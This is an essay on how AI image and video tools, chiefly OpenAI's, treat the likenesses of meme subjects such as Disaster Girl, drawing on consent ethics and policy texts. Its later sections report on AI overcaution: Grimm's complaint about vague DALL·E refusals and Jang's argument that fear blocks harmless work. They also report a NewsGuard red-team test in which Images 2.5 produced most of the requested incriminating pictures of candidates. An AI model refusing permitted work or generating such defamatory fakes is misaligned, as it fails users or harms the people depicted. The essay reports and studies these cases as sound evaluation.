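In its July 2022 content policy for DALL·E 2, an early image generator, OpenAI told users not to upload pictures of people without their consent and not to create images of public figures (reproduced in Grimm, 2026, *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*). To prevent deepfakes, OpenAI also refused any upload that showed a realistic face, even if the face was the user's own or the person shown had agreed.

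Other parts of that policy would have ruled out many memes. It counted "mocking" a person as harassment, and most Bad Luck Brian captions mock him. It also banned images of theft and vandalism, so users could not have made a picture of Scumbag Steve stealing a lighter. OpenAI dropped the ban on realistic faces on 19 September 2022 but kept the rules on consent and public figures for the time being.

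OpenAI was more cautious with video. When it released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, it let only some users upload pictures of people. In a letter posted on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI gave "potential misuse" as the reason.

The biggest change for still images came in March 2025 with the ChatGPT image generator that people used for Ghibli-style memes. According to the passage Willison quotes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT could now depict adult public figures from a text prompt alone. (A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) OpenAI tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, and it let public figures opt out of being depicted.

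Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wanted rules that treated everyone equally, and did not want OpenAI to judge who was "important enough" to protect. BGR quotes her as saying the list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". On that reading, Zoë Roth could join it without arguing about whether Disaster Girl is a public figure, but she would have to know the list existed. A commentary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, noted that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. Politicians have staff to look out for such things, so Roth may be less likely to know about the list than they are.

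In July 2025 OpenAI published stricter guidance on photos, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, which told users not to edit images of "any real individual without their explicit consent." Four months earlier, thousands of people had done this with memes. It isn't clear whether the guidance is still in force.

Sora 2 followed that autumn with a system based on permission. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person. Users who wanted to appear in videos could instead create a "cameo" (later renamed a "character") of their own face and voice. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), only the person shown decided who could use their character, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that included it, even other users' drafts, and delete any of them. An optional stricter setting limited embarrassing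 situations and major changes to their appearance.

Sora's character feature would have suited András Arató, who could have let fans make Hide the Pain Harold videos and then removed the political ones. It offered less to a meme subject who had never used Sora. By March 2026, users could also make videos from photos of other people. For these, OpenAI relied on the user's declaration that everyone shown had agreed, whereas for a character it obtained permission from the person shown. OpenAI restricted these videos more than those made with characters, and was stricter still with pictures of children, so it might have blocked the Disaster Girl photo even with that declaration.

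Critics thought OpenAI had acted too late. KPBS (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted outlandish videos of figures such as the late children's presenter Mister Rogers only after family estates and an actors' union objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, questioned whether it served society to release the tool first and strengthen its safeguards later.

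Sora shut down too soon for anyone to judge how well its characters feature worked for private people. In March 2026 Disney, which had licensed its own characters for Sora, said it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said software developers' access would end on 24 September.

OpenAI still offers image generation in ChatGPT, and the latest version can make animated GIFs. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, announced the feature and said people were creating four billion images a week. The model draws a series of frames that play as a loop. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) lists social media memes among its uses. A GIF has no sound, but the model could make Disaster Girl turn her head, much as Dream Machine did in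 2024.

### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November 2026, forbid using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." The rule allows a realistic picture if the person has consented, and a picture made without consent if nobody could mistake it for a real one. It does not distinguish between private people and public figures.

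The policies also prohibit harassment, defamation, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. Unlike the Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act, they contain no exception for satire. Read literally, their likeness rule therefore prohibits a convincing fake photo of a politician even if its maker meant it as a joke.

The policies ban any sexualised content involving children. They also ban "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", which seems to describe many of the Little Fatty posters. But OpenAI lists this rule under teenagers' use of its products, so it may have meant the rule to cover what teenage users see rather than children in other people's pictures.

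The July 2025 guidance is stricter than the policies because it requires consent for any edit. If OpenAI still applies it, a user who uploads the Disaster Girl photo needs Roth's permission even to turn it into a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photo. Generating a similar cartoon from a written description may not require permission.

The guidance also depends on what counts as an edit. *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model* (Growcoot, 2026) points out that ChatGPT treats an uploaded photo much like a text prompt and generates a new picture instead of altering the original. Growcoot tried this on a colleague in September, with Images 2.5. The first result looked little like the colleague, but the second was "unnervingly" close. To the user this is editing, and OpenAI probably meant the rule to cover it, but every such edit is also generative reuse.

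### Eight requests about Disaster Girl

Disaster Girl is a good test of these rules because Roth was four in the photo and is now an adult. The table gives the most likely reading of OpenAI's policies, but ChatGPT's behavior does not always match that reading.

| Request | Under OpenAI's policies | Less intrusive alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the meme | Allowed | Leave out details of Roth's present life |
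| Caption the template | Allowed, unless the caption harasses or defames her | Joke about a situation, not about Roth |
| Write a story about the "Disaster Girl" character | Allowed | Give the girl an invented name and family |
| Write a story in which Zoë Roth commits arson as an adult | Not allowed if readers could believe it; otherwise unclear | Use an invented arsonist |
| Make a new realistic picture of her | Needs consent if it could pass as real | Show an invented girl in the same pose, or draw a cartoon |
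| Make a video in which she speaks | As for the picture, with a further rule on copying her voice | Animate an invented girl with an invented voice |
| Make an advertisement | Needs consent if it could pass as real; no specific rule on selling products | License the photo and ask Roth, or use an invented person |
| Make a humiliating or sexual image | Sexual images banned; humiliating ones banned if they amount to harassment | For a humiliating joke, mock the situation without showing her; for a sexual image, none |

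Explaining a meme is the easiest request to handle. The relevant rule protects private and sensitive information, and an assistant can describe Disaster Girl's training fire and NFT sale without revealing any. It is unclear from the rule how much biographical detail is too much when someone has given interviews for nine years. Technoviking is a simpler case because an assistant can explain the video and the court case without trying to identify him.

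A caption leaves the photo unchanged, so whether an assistant should write one depends mostly on the rules on harassment and defamation, not the likeness rule. "They didn't give me a Barbie so I gave them a barbecue" is a joke about an imaginary child, while a caption that names Roth as a suspect in a recent fire accuses a real person. OpenAI doesn't explain in its policies when a joke about a meme counts as a claim about the person in it, so the assistant has to judge from the wording.

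### The character and the named woman

One story request is about Disaster Girl, a character whose only trait is that she starts disasters and enjoys them. A writer can invent a job, a past and an adult life for her without saying anything about a real person. The other is about Zoë Roth, who works as a technology researcher, has a family and already worries about what people find when they search for her. A story about her burning down an office could appear in the same search results as her work.

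OpenAI's likeness rule probably doesn't cover either story, because the rule concerns how a person looks or sounds. The ban on defamation applies to text, but the policies don't define defamation. Labeling a story as fiction makes readers less likely to believe it, though a user can copy the story without the label. Most of the harm to Heidi Yeh came from a false story in plain text. An assistant therefore has good reason to refuse to write a realistic account of Roth committing arson, or to offer the same plot with an invented culprit.

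Using the real name is not always harmful. A story in which Zoë Roth travels back in time and puts out the Great Fire of London shows her in a good light, and nobody would believe it happened. None of OpenAI's rules clearly forbids such a story. Roth might still dislike it, since she has said that the meme gets in the way of her career, but a rule against every story she might dislike would also prohibit much ordinary comic writing about real people.

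Leaving out the name doesn't always make a story safe, either. If a story's "Disaster Girl" grew up in Mebane, sold an NFT, became a technology researcher and then set fire to her office, readers who knew the meme would recognise Roth at once. The assistant should consider how much of the real woman's life is in the story, as well as whether the prompt names her. Names matter even less with pictures, because a meme's title can be used in place of a person's name.

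### Pictures, speech and advertising

The likeness rule gives odd results for realistic pictures. A generated photo of Roth as a four-year-old in front of the sinking Titanic could not confuse anyone about what happened, so it may be allowed without consent. A photo of her as an adult at a barbecue needs consent because it is believable, even though it is much less unkind. Like the Danish bill, the rule targets deception and leaves most questions of taste to other rules.

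OpenAI's policies don't specify whether a new picture of the four-year-old counts as a picture of a child or of an adult. Treating it as a picture of a child is safer, because the software that checks the output detects a small girl and viewers will see one too, whatever her age is now.

Showing an invented girl in the same pose avoids inventing an event in Roth's life. It works best if the setting also changes. As Bariach and colleagues' definition suggests, people can recognise someone from things other than a face, so a different child smiling in front of the same burning house would still remind many of them of Roth. Most viewers would take that image as a re-enactment, though, and it would be hard to use as a fake photo of her.

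OpenAI has not offered an app for making a talking video of Roth since Sora closed, but other companies' tools can make one. A still photo contains no voice, so the software has to invent one. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI has since October 2026 required users to get a person's express consent before reproducing their voice and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. If the invented voice sounds nothing like Roth's, the rule about reproducing a voice doesn't apply. The video would still show her saying things she never said, so the decision would depend on whether viewers could take it for real.

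The policies have no specific rule about using a stranger's face in advertising. An obviously fake advertisement could satisfy the likeness rule and still break the law, because many US states protect people against commercial use of their likeness, whether or not the image is realistic. OpenAI tells users that its rules do not replace legal requirements. It also bans political campaigning, so ChatGPT should refuse to make a post like the one Steve King's committee published, even if the post doesn't include Success Kid.

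The rules on sexual images are the clearest. OpenAI bans sexual images of people who haven't consented, and all sexual images of anyone under 18. A sexual image of Roth as a four-year-old is therefore forbidden even though she is now an adult. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November, also announced a new tool to detect such material.

Humiliation is harder to judge. The ban on harassment clearly covers a user who makes picture after picture to torment someone, but perhaps not a single cruel joke. People also differ in what humiliates them. Roth was uneasy about her face on Hitler's body, while Qian Zhijun disliked bad retouching as well as the sexual edits. An assistant can't know such preferences, though it can notice when a joke is about a person's body. If a user shared the 67 Kid's picture and asked to make him look more monstrous,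 the rule against shaming minors for their appearance would be a good reason to refuse.

### Tests of what the software does

In its September system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI says a language model checks requests for violations before generation starts. A second model, which can read both text and images, then checks the uploaded images together with the prompt, and later the finished image.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. An unsafe picture reached the user for about 1.1% of the prompts with one version of the model and 1.4% with the other. The rates were 1.6% and 1.5% in the category that includes fake or compromising pictures of real people, along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people.

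An outside test found a far higher failure rate. NewsGuard, an organisation that checks the reliability of news, asked Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates for the US Congress. Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Images 2.5 complied with 16 of the 20 requests. One picture showed a candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that the two ever met.

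OpenAI's figure for political images was below 1%, so the two tests' results differ sharply. NewsGuard's sample was small and concentrated on one kind of request. OpenAI used many kinds of prompt, and an automated grader decided which pictures broke the rules. A grader that looks for violence or nudity might not flag a picture of two people at a party, because recognizing the harm requires knowing who they are and that they never met.

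Neither test covered meme subjects. NewsGuard's results are still a bad sign for them, because its prompts named well-known candidates shortly before an election, when companies have strong reasons to be careful. When a user uploads a photo of a private person without naming them, the software has less information it can use to detect that a scene is false. Private people may be safer when the user supplies only a name, since the model is less likely to have learned their faces.

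ChatGPT reliably tones down at least some requests. In 2026 OpenAI began having it respond to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons. *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a reporter's request for a photorealistic image of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. ChatGPT produced an illustration, and when the reporter asked again for realism, it produced only a better illustration. This was one reporter's experience, and the request didn't name anyone.

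### Blocked jokes and exposed people

Grimm's paper is partly a complaint about refusals. Grimm first asked DALL·E 2 for a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, a painter famous for both subjects. In response, Grimm got a warning that the request might break the rules and that further violations could lead to suspension, with no explanation of which rule was at issue. Grimm argues that such vague warnings make users avoid anything near the limits, including work that would have been acceptable. The paper describes one person's experience of rules that OpenAI has since replaced, but an unexplained refusal to write a harmless caption could have the same effect.

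Jang made a similar argument from inside the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, she wrote that fear of the worst case can prevent a great deal of unseen good, and that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create. Her point is hard to test with published figures, because the Images 2.5 system card counts unsafe pictures that got through but not harmless jokes that the software blocked.

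People whose likenesses others use make the opposite complaint. In October 2025, MPR News quoted United Talent Agency, which represents performers, as demanding "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" from Sora and similar tools. Private people can face much worse than lost income. BHRC's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* mentions a woman who received AI-generated images of herself hanging from a noose and screaming in flames. The summary doesn't identify the software that made them, so they aren't evidence against any one company's rules.

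A convincing fake picture of Roth would harm her more than a refusal would harm a user who wanted to see Disaster Girl at a barbecue, because the user can make another joke but Roth can't easily get rid of the fake. This is a reason for caution with realistic pictures of private people, but a much weaker reason to refuse captions, explanations or stories about the character, which people have been writing without AI since 2008.

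Assistants can also change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. When testers tried to get it to produce harmful images, 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. OpenAI could use the same approach for meme subjects by having the assistant draw an invented girl or a cartoon and tell the user why. A cartoon would stop an employer from mistaking the scene for evidence of something the person did. It would have done little for Qian, who hated the edits even though he knew nobody believed them.

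## Does going viral amount to consent?

Going viral does not amount to consent. Consent has to come from the person in the picture, and pictures go viral because strangers copy them, often before that person has heard of the meme. Later actions by that person, such as licensing the photo or praising other people's versions, can be consent to particular uses. Some reuse may be acceptable without consent, but it has to be justified on other grounds.

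### Five conditions

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of valid consent mainly for medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person giving consent must be competent, informed and acting voluntarily. They consent to someone else doing a particular thing under a particular description, which sets the scope of the consent, and they can usually withdraw it. Consent to a joke need not be as formal as consent to surgery, but the same five conditions are a useful test.

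Competence is the ability to understand a decision and make it. Sam Griner was 11 months old when his mother photographed him on the beach, so he lacked the competence to agree to become Success Kid.

The person must also understand what they are authorising. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats competence and free choice as insufficient without this. András Arató knew what stock photos were for, but he expected to see himself on a hospital's website, not in a meme. Medicine has three standards for how much a patient needs to know: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know. Most people would want to know that strangers might mock them for twenty years. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the person doesn't take it. Most meme subjects had no such opportunity,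 because nobody approached them.

A coerced choice isn't voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. Ghyslain Raza's schoolmates released his tape, so he made no choice about releasing it that could be judged voluntary or involuntary.

Even a signed agreement may cover only some uses of a photo. Heidi Yeh said she had agreed to newspaper and magazine advertisements for one clinic, and the photo's popularity can't widen that agreement. People can consent to broader use, as they do when they give blood in a US medical trial and authorise its use in any future trial, which the rules have allowed since 2018. But those donors agree to the broad use, and a person doesn't agree to anything just because others copy their photo.

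If going viral were a form of consent, hardly anyone could withdraw it, whereas research participants can leave a study at any time. The dancer in the Technoviking video objected and won in court, but the order applied only to the artist who had filmed him.

### Silence, cooperation and money

People can consent without words. A patient who holds out an arm when a nurse approaches with a syringe gives tacit consent, because both of them know what the gesture means. There is no similar convention that a boy at a basketball game agrees to the use of his likeness in a horror video by staying silent, so the lack of a statement from the 67 Kid does not count as consent.

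Presumed consent is a weaker idea. Some countries and hospitals treat people as organ donors unless they have opted out, and critics call the "consent" in such policies a fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that defenders might be making. One is that the dead person did agree, which is usually false. The other is that the person would have agreed if asked, because most people would and nothing suggests that this one was different.

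The second version could excuse some memes. Zoë Roth would probably have agreed to most of the disaster jokes, but not to every edit of the meme. A user who knows only the template can't tell which edits she would accept, and has a strong incentive to guess that she would accept theirs.

Subjects who joined in are a harder case. Blake Boston performed as Scumbag Steve and sold an NFT of the meme, and it would be unfair of him to complain about a new caption of the kind he has praised. But he accepted a joke about a character, which doesn't mean he agreed to a generated video of himself robbing a stranger. Similarly, an implied licence to copy a photo would be little evidence of permission to use the face in it.

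It is also debatable how freely subjects join in. Kyle Craven told Roth that selling was the only way for people in memes to take control. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is voluntary in a "no choice" situation, where someone has no decent alternative to an offer. On one view, consent is involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away. By that test, Roth's NFT sale was voluntary, because the buyer took no options from her. The strangers who spread the photo did take away her option to remain unknown, so they have a weaker case than the buyer for citing her later cooperation as consent.

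### Reasons to allow reuse without consent

An act can be permissible without consent. For example, one can defend an opt-out organ policy on the grounds that it hugely benefits patients and does little harm to the dead, without claiming that the dead agreed. Four common defences of memes work the same way. If they succeed, they justify some reuse without showing that the subject consented to it.

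One defence is that a famous meme has become shared culture. Thousands of people have added to Disaster Girl since 2008, and the original photo is now only part of the meme. If Roth could veto every version, an old and widely understood joke could suddenly become unacceptable. This is a good argument for captions and established edits, but a weaker one for new realistic scenes, since the shared joke would survive without them. Most people who enjoy the meme also don't have to explain it to an employer, as the person pictured might.

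Another defence is that the character is separate from the person. This works well for text, as long as a story about "Steve" borrows nothing from Blake Boston's life. It works less well for realistic pictures, because Steve's only face is Boston's, and a viewer who doesn't know the meme won't know that the man in the picture is meant to be a character.

Free expression is a stronger reason, particularly for parody. A rule that required consent for every depiction would let politicians and companies forbid mockery of themselves. Bariach and colleagues discuss a case in which a coffee company in Israel advertised with a George Clooney lookalike. Clooney was the face of its competitor Nespresso, so the joke depended on the resemblance. Israel's Supreme Court decided that the aim was to ridicule Nespresso, and that a reasonable viewer would not mistake the actor for Clooney.

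Private people in memes are rarely the target of the joke. When someone labels the figures in Distracted Boyfriend "capitalism" and "socialism", the joke isn't about the model who goes by Mario, and another picture of a man looking over his shoulder could make the same point. It would probably be less funny, because recognising the template is part of the pleasure. That is a reason to let people caption the existing photo, but a weak reason to generate a realistic video of Mario doing something new.

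The last defence is that most uses are harmless. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* describes a "rising counter-chorus" of claims that deepfakes are not essentially bad. Doctors also need less consent when less is at stake. They may not need permission to look at a mole on someone's cheek from across a desk, but they clearly need it for an intimate examination. By the same reasoning, a realistic scene in someone's bedroom needs a great deal of consent, unlike a caption about sandcastles on Success Kid, which needs little or none.

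There are two good replies. First, low risk can excuse a failure to ask, but it doesn't excuse ignoring a refusal. A busy nurse might not owe a patient a long explanation of a blood test, but must not draw blood from someone who refuses, and Technoviking has refused. Second, small harms can add up. Although no single caption did it alone, the captions together pushed the meme above Roth's work in her search results.

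### Nissenbaum: the norms of the original setting

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), gives a reason to object to the reuse of a picture even if it was never secret. Nissenbaum wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where anyone can see what the cameras record. She argues that information comes with the norms of the setting in which people share it, and that breaking any of these norms violates privacy. Some norms determine what information is appropriate in that setting, and others determine who may pass it on.

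The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a social research textbook, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records. Many patients wouldn't mind if another doctor received them, but would object if a marketing company bought them. Nissenbaum therefore describes privacy as a right to the "appropriate flow" of personal information, not a right to secrecy or to control.

She has since set out five features of any such flow in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. The last, the transmission principle, is the set of terms on which information passes from one person to another. The table applies all five to the Scumbag Steve photo.

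| Feature | Myspace, about 2006 | Reddit, 2011 | A generated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Boston's mother | Strangers | Anyone with a generator |
| Recipient | People looking at her page | Anyone online | Anyone online |
| Subject | Blake Boston | Boston, as "Steve" | Boston, possibly as "Steve" |
| Type of information | A family photo | The photo and an invented habit | An invented event |
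| Transmission principle | She chose to share it | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |

Almost everything except the photo changed between the first two columns, so "she put it on the internet" is a poor defence of the captions. Susan Boston posted the photo for people to look at, but making her son a symbol of petty theft fell outside the norms of a family's Myspace page.

The main difficulty with using the theory here, however, is that norms change. Captioning a stranger's photo is normal on a meme forum, and after eighteen years one could argue that Disaster Girl belongs more to that setting than to the family album. But if habit were enough, constant surveillance would also become acceptable once people got used to it, which Nissenbaum plainly did not intend. We need another reason to prefer one setting's norms, such as whether the person shown helped form them. Roth arguably helped form the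 norms for Disaster Girl edits, but Technoviking had no part in forming those for edits of him.

The last column of the table raises another objection. An overview by the arts organisation Ars Electronica describes contextual integrity as an account of "the transfer of personal information", and an invented scene transfers no facts about anyone's life. One answer is that the face is itself information, which the user took from one setting to make a picture for another. Canada's Privacy Commissioner went further and treated the generated picture as personal information. Even so, the theory explains the misuse of the source photo better than what is wrong with the new scene.

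### De Ruiter: a face doing what its owner did not do

Many explanations of why deepfakes are wrong point to their effects. The Oxford philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick lists psychological harm, damaged reputations, loss of trust in recordings and social injustice. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter asks whether deepfakes are wrong even without those effects, and concludes that they are "morally suspect" but not wrong in themselves. In her view, whether a particular deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether viewers are deceived, and what the maker intended.

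The first matters most to her, and she begins her defense of it with Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Making someone's face do what that person would refuse to do breaks this principle. But many other acts break it too, and Kant identifies the self with the mind, so his principle can't explain why using a face is special.

De Ruiter draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. Others know us by our face and voice, and we form our social identity partly through how we present them. A realistic fake interferes with this process. De Ruiter infers a right to "digital self-representation", which forbids manipulating digital data of a person's image or voice to produce hyper-realistic footage that the person would object to. This right is limited, since people can't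 dictate every way others represent them online.

De Ruiter's account explains why animating the Disaster Girl photo is more serious than captioning it, even if both jokes are equally mild. It also answers the claim that the character is separate from the person, because a film actor performs the fiction, while a deepfake uses the image of someone who performed nothing. De Ruiter adds that a non-consensual sexual deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else sees it, so damage to reputation cannot be the whole problem.

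Her right to digital self-representation wouldn't cover a false story like the one about Yeh, or obvious paste-ups like those of Qian Zhijun. Other rules would have to deal with these cases.

De Ruiter is also less strict about consent than her main argument suggests. She would accept a deepfake made with the person's agreement, or at least without their "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval". Under the weaker test, a user can go ahead without asking. Arató has praised pictures that put him into famous artworks, so a new one in that style would probably pass. If a private person has never spoken about the meme, the user again has to guess whether they would disapprove.

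One objection is that this makes right and wrong depend on the subject's taste, so a vain politician could make satire wrong just by disliking it. The right De Ruiter proposes allows cartoons and open criticism, but it is unclear whether it allows realistic satire. It may be best to give a private person's objection more weight than a politician's, because the public has less need to mock private people.

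Consent also doesn't make every fake acceptable. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team, with his consent, secretly commissions a fake recording of him insulting a minority, so that he can win votes while denying he said it. Making the recording is still wrong because of what his team hopes to achieve.

Fakes can also mislead people about consent. The Blog of the APA's *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025) discusses a fake video of a woman laughing at racist jokes. The video falsely suggests that she laughed at the jokes and that someone recorded her with her consent. A realistic clip of Roth posing at a second fire could likewise make people think she was happy to act out the meme again.

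Unlike pictures, chatbots and interactive characters can respond to people. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* distinguishes control over how others present a person from control over the relationships that the imitation makes possible. An interactive Harold would let strangers joke, argue or flirt with an imitation of Arató, whereas the digital twin he agreed to only read out scripts.

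### Agreeing to pictures that do not exist yet

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, doubt that a meme subject could solve these problems by agreeing in advance to anything. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, they describe a "scope problem". Nobody can list everything a model might produce, so a person can't consider it all before agreeing. For example, a voice actor might let a company use his recordings for audiobooks, but the same model could also generate hate speech, a political endorsement or financial advice in his voice.

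In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) had already made a similar objection to website privacy policies. She argued that clearer policies would not help enough because people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wanted each social setting to have its own rules limiting what websites may collect and share.

This argument can be taken too far. Patients consent to operations without foreseeing every detail, and there are logical limits to how specific any consent can be. Arató consented to new content by limiting it to a set of scripts. Someone could also limit it by description, for instance by allowing any comic scene that is not political, religious or sexual.

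Completely open permission is more doubtful, but it may be possible. Some philosophers think consent can be valid when people know that they understand the risks poorly and still prefer to go ahead. On that view, an adult could permit any use of his likeness while knowing that he doesn't fully understand the risks. We could accept that permission because he told us he was giving it, but we can't infer it from the number of people who shared his photo.

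### People who cannot be asked

When a small child needs medical treatment, the rules let a proxy, usually a parent, decide. Parents also decide for small children who appear in memes, but they may own the copyright, earn money from the photo or enjoy the attention. These interests make their permission a less reliable judgement of what is good for the child.

A parent has this authority because the child can't decide, so it should end once the child can. The child's refusal may have to override it even before then. People who can't give valid consent can often still refuse in a way that others should respect, at least when it concerns what is done to their bodies. If the same applies to pictures, a 12-year-old who hates her meme shouldn't have to wait until she is 18 for her parents to stop licensing it.

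Companies that bought licences for Success Kid relied on Laney Griner's permission, so their old advertisements didn't become wrongful when her son Sam grew up. But now that he is an adult, anyone who wants to generate a new scene with him should ask him, even if the scene shows him as a baby. His mother's permission covered uses of her photo at the time, and she no longer has the authority to decide how his likeness is used.

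Unidentified people have no one to speak for them, and asking them would mean finding them first. For someone like Technoviking, being found may be worse than being in the meme. He has at least made his refusal known through lawyers. When an unidentified person has said nothing, the safest course is to discuss or caption the existing picture and use an invented person in any realistic new scene. The user loses little, and no one has to trace the person in the meme.

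When the person has died, de Ruiter suggests asking the next of kin, who usually know best what the person wanted. She admits that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly over large sums. People can also leave instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did when he prohibited commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives, so a foundation in Spain authorised the artificial Dalí that greets visitors at a museum in Florida.

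*Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* considers therapy in which a mourner talks to a deepfake of someone who has died. It argues that using the person's image would be unethical if they had objected while alive, but permissible if nobody knows what they wanted and the therapy clearly benefits the patient. A meme about a dead stranger rarely has such a benefit, so the same reasoning would forbid many jokes that use realistic likenesses of the dead. The article also mentions a proposal for digital "do not resurrect" orders, which a meme subject could sign as easily as an actor.

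Bariach and colleagues trace disputes over likeness back to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed.

### Evidence about what people accept

Of the tests above, presumed consent depends on what most people would agree to, and de Ruiter's weaker test depends on what they would probably oppose. There is little evidence about either.

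De Ruiter quotes four women whom a journalist interviewed in 2019 about sexual deepfakes of them. One, Kate, said a doctored photo is static and can be obviously false, but "when it's your own face reacting and moving, there's this panic". Another said it felt "weird and gross" to see her face where it should not be. Their accounts support de Ruiter's view that moving fakes are worse than older edits. But we can't infer from four people's experience of sexual videos how people would feel about an AI picture of themselves as an astronaut.

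No survey seems to have asked people specifically about AI pictures of meme subjects. Interviews with the subjects are not a good substitute, because those who speak publicly are more likely to have accepted the meme or to have something to sell, while those who hate the attention tend to stay silent. A useful survey would ask people to imagine being the subject, and would separate captions from realistic scenes and harmless scenes from humiliating ones. Even a large majority in favour would not justify overriding a subject's refusal.

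### Finer-grained permission

Instead of a single yes or no, people could specify what they allow. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose a system that checks permission each time someone requests a picture, song or video. The authors work at Sony AI, and their main example is music. The system would work as follows:

1. An AI agent reads the request and picks out any specific person or work.
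2. A second agent looks them up in a registry, where people have recorded what they permit.
3. If the registry has no entry, the system refuses. If it has one, the agent compares the request with the conditions.
4. If everything matches, the system generates the result and logs it, so that the person can receive credit and payment.

People could limit their permission to certain purposes, platforms or periods, and change or revoke it later. The musician Grimes, for example, lets others use her voice in their original songs. If a user asked for "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the system would refuse because that song belongs to someone else, and would suggest a request she allows.

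For private people, the proposal's best feature is that the system refuses when a person has no entry. Meta's switches and OpenAI's opt-out list protect only people who have heard of them. Under this proposal, Technoviking would be protected without having to register and reveal his identity. The table shows how the system might treat some requests about Success Kid if Sam Griner had not registered. These are predictions, since the paper doesn't discuss memes.

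| Request | How the system might classify it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Success Kid as an astronaut" | A specific person or work | Refused |
| "A baby on a beach with a clenched fist" | A general description | Allowed, even if the result resembles Sam |
| The original photo, uploaded with "make this move" | Unclear | Refused if the system recognises the photo |
| A user's photo of her own baby, with the same instruction | The user's own material | Allowed |

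The third row shows a weakness in how Hutiri and colleagues handle permission, which they treat as implicit when users supply original material, such as a photo they took. A system that mistook the Success Kid photo for the user's own would accept it, and uploading the template is the easiest way to reuse a meme. The registry would also need two permissions, one from the photographer and one from the person shown.

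Hutiri and colleagues raise other problems with their proposal. They don't know how accurately the agents could check requests, or how to stop users from tricking them. Someone would have to run the registry across countries with different laws, and companies would have to join. Famous artists might earn most of the money. The proposal hasn't been tested at scale.

Pistilli and Trevelin question whether anyone can really withdraw consent from an AI system. It is difficult to remove the influence of someone's photos from a model that has been trained on them. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", and one method divides the training data into sections so that removing a photo requires retraining only on the section that contained it. This is hard to do for large models, and it doesn't remove pictures that people have already shared. Those pictures may become training data for the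 next model, and each time this happens, the link to the original permission weakens, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent decay". A registry that checks every request would help with new pictures, but only on services that use it.

They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people use their freedom to agree to something that later limits it. A young Arató who allowed every comic use of his face might find at 70 that strangers know only the comic version of him. People who have to approve hundreds of requests stop reading them, so giving people more detailed choices could make them choose less carefully.

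For these reasons, Pistilli and Trevelin want developers and regulators to carry more of the burden. They favour treating consent as a waiver of what people can normally expect from one another. Applied to memes, this would mean starting from the expectation that strangers won't put a private person into realistic invented scenes, then considering whether that person has waived it. Arató waived it for Colossyan's scripts, and Roth has arguably waived it for disaster edits. But the expectation may weaken as AI pictures become common, and people could then lose this protection without waiving it.
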